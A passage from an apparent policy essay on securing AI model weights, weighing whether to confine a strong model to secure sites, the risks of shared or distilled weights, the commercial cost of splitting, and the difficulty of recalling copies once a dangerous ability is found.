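This works only if the company keeps the two sets of weights separate. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) makes the general point that a model's weights are only as well protected as the weakest chip or site running the model. Because Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights, moving Mythos 5 into an enclave would have achieved little while Fable 5 ran on public clouds. Running a rounded copy of the strong model on the ordinary fleet would undermine the split in the same way. Theft of a weaker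 model trained on the strong model's answers would do less harm, though the weaker model could still have some of the strong model's abilities.

The company would also lose sales. If a rival offers an equally capable model to everyone, customers can switch, and a thief can steal the rival's weights instead. Splitting is therefore easiest to justify when the strong model mainly does the company's own research, when it is well ahead of anything on public servers, or when a law binds all developers equally. A time limit could reduce the cost of splitting. For example, the company might keep a new model in secure sites for its first six months and release it more widely once others have caught up, provided its dangerous abilities are no longer unusual.

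The draft lets the company decide which models are too dangerous for the ordinary fleet, though the company has a financial reason to set that threshold high. It may also discover a model's dangerous ability only after copying the weights to thousands of hosts. Nevo suggests that pilot sites could house such models in an emergency. The company would then have to erase every other copy, including those on machines it doesn't own, and this wouldn't help if someone had already stolen one.
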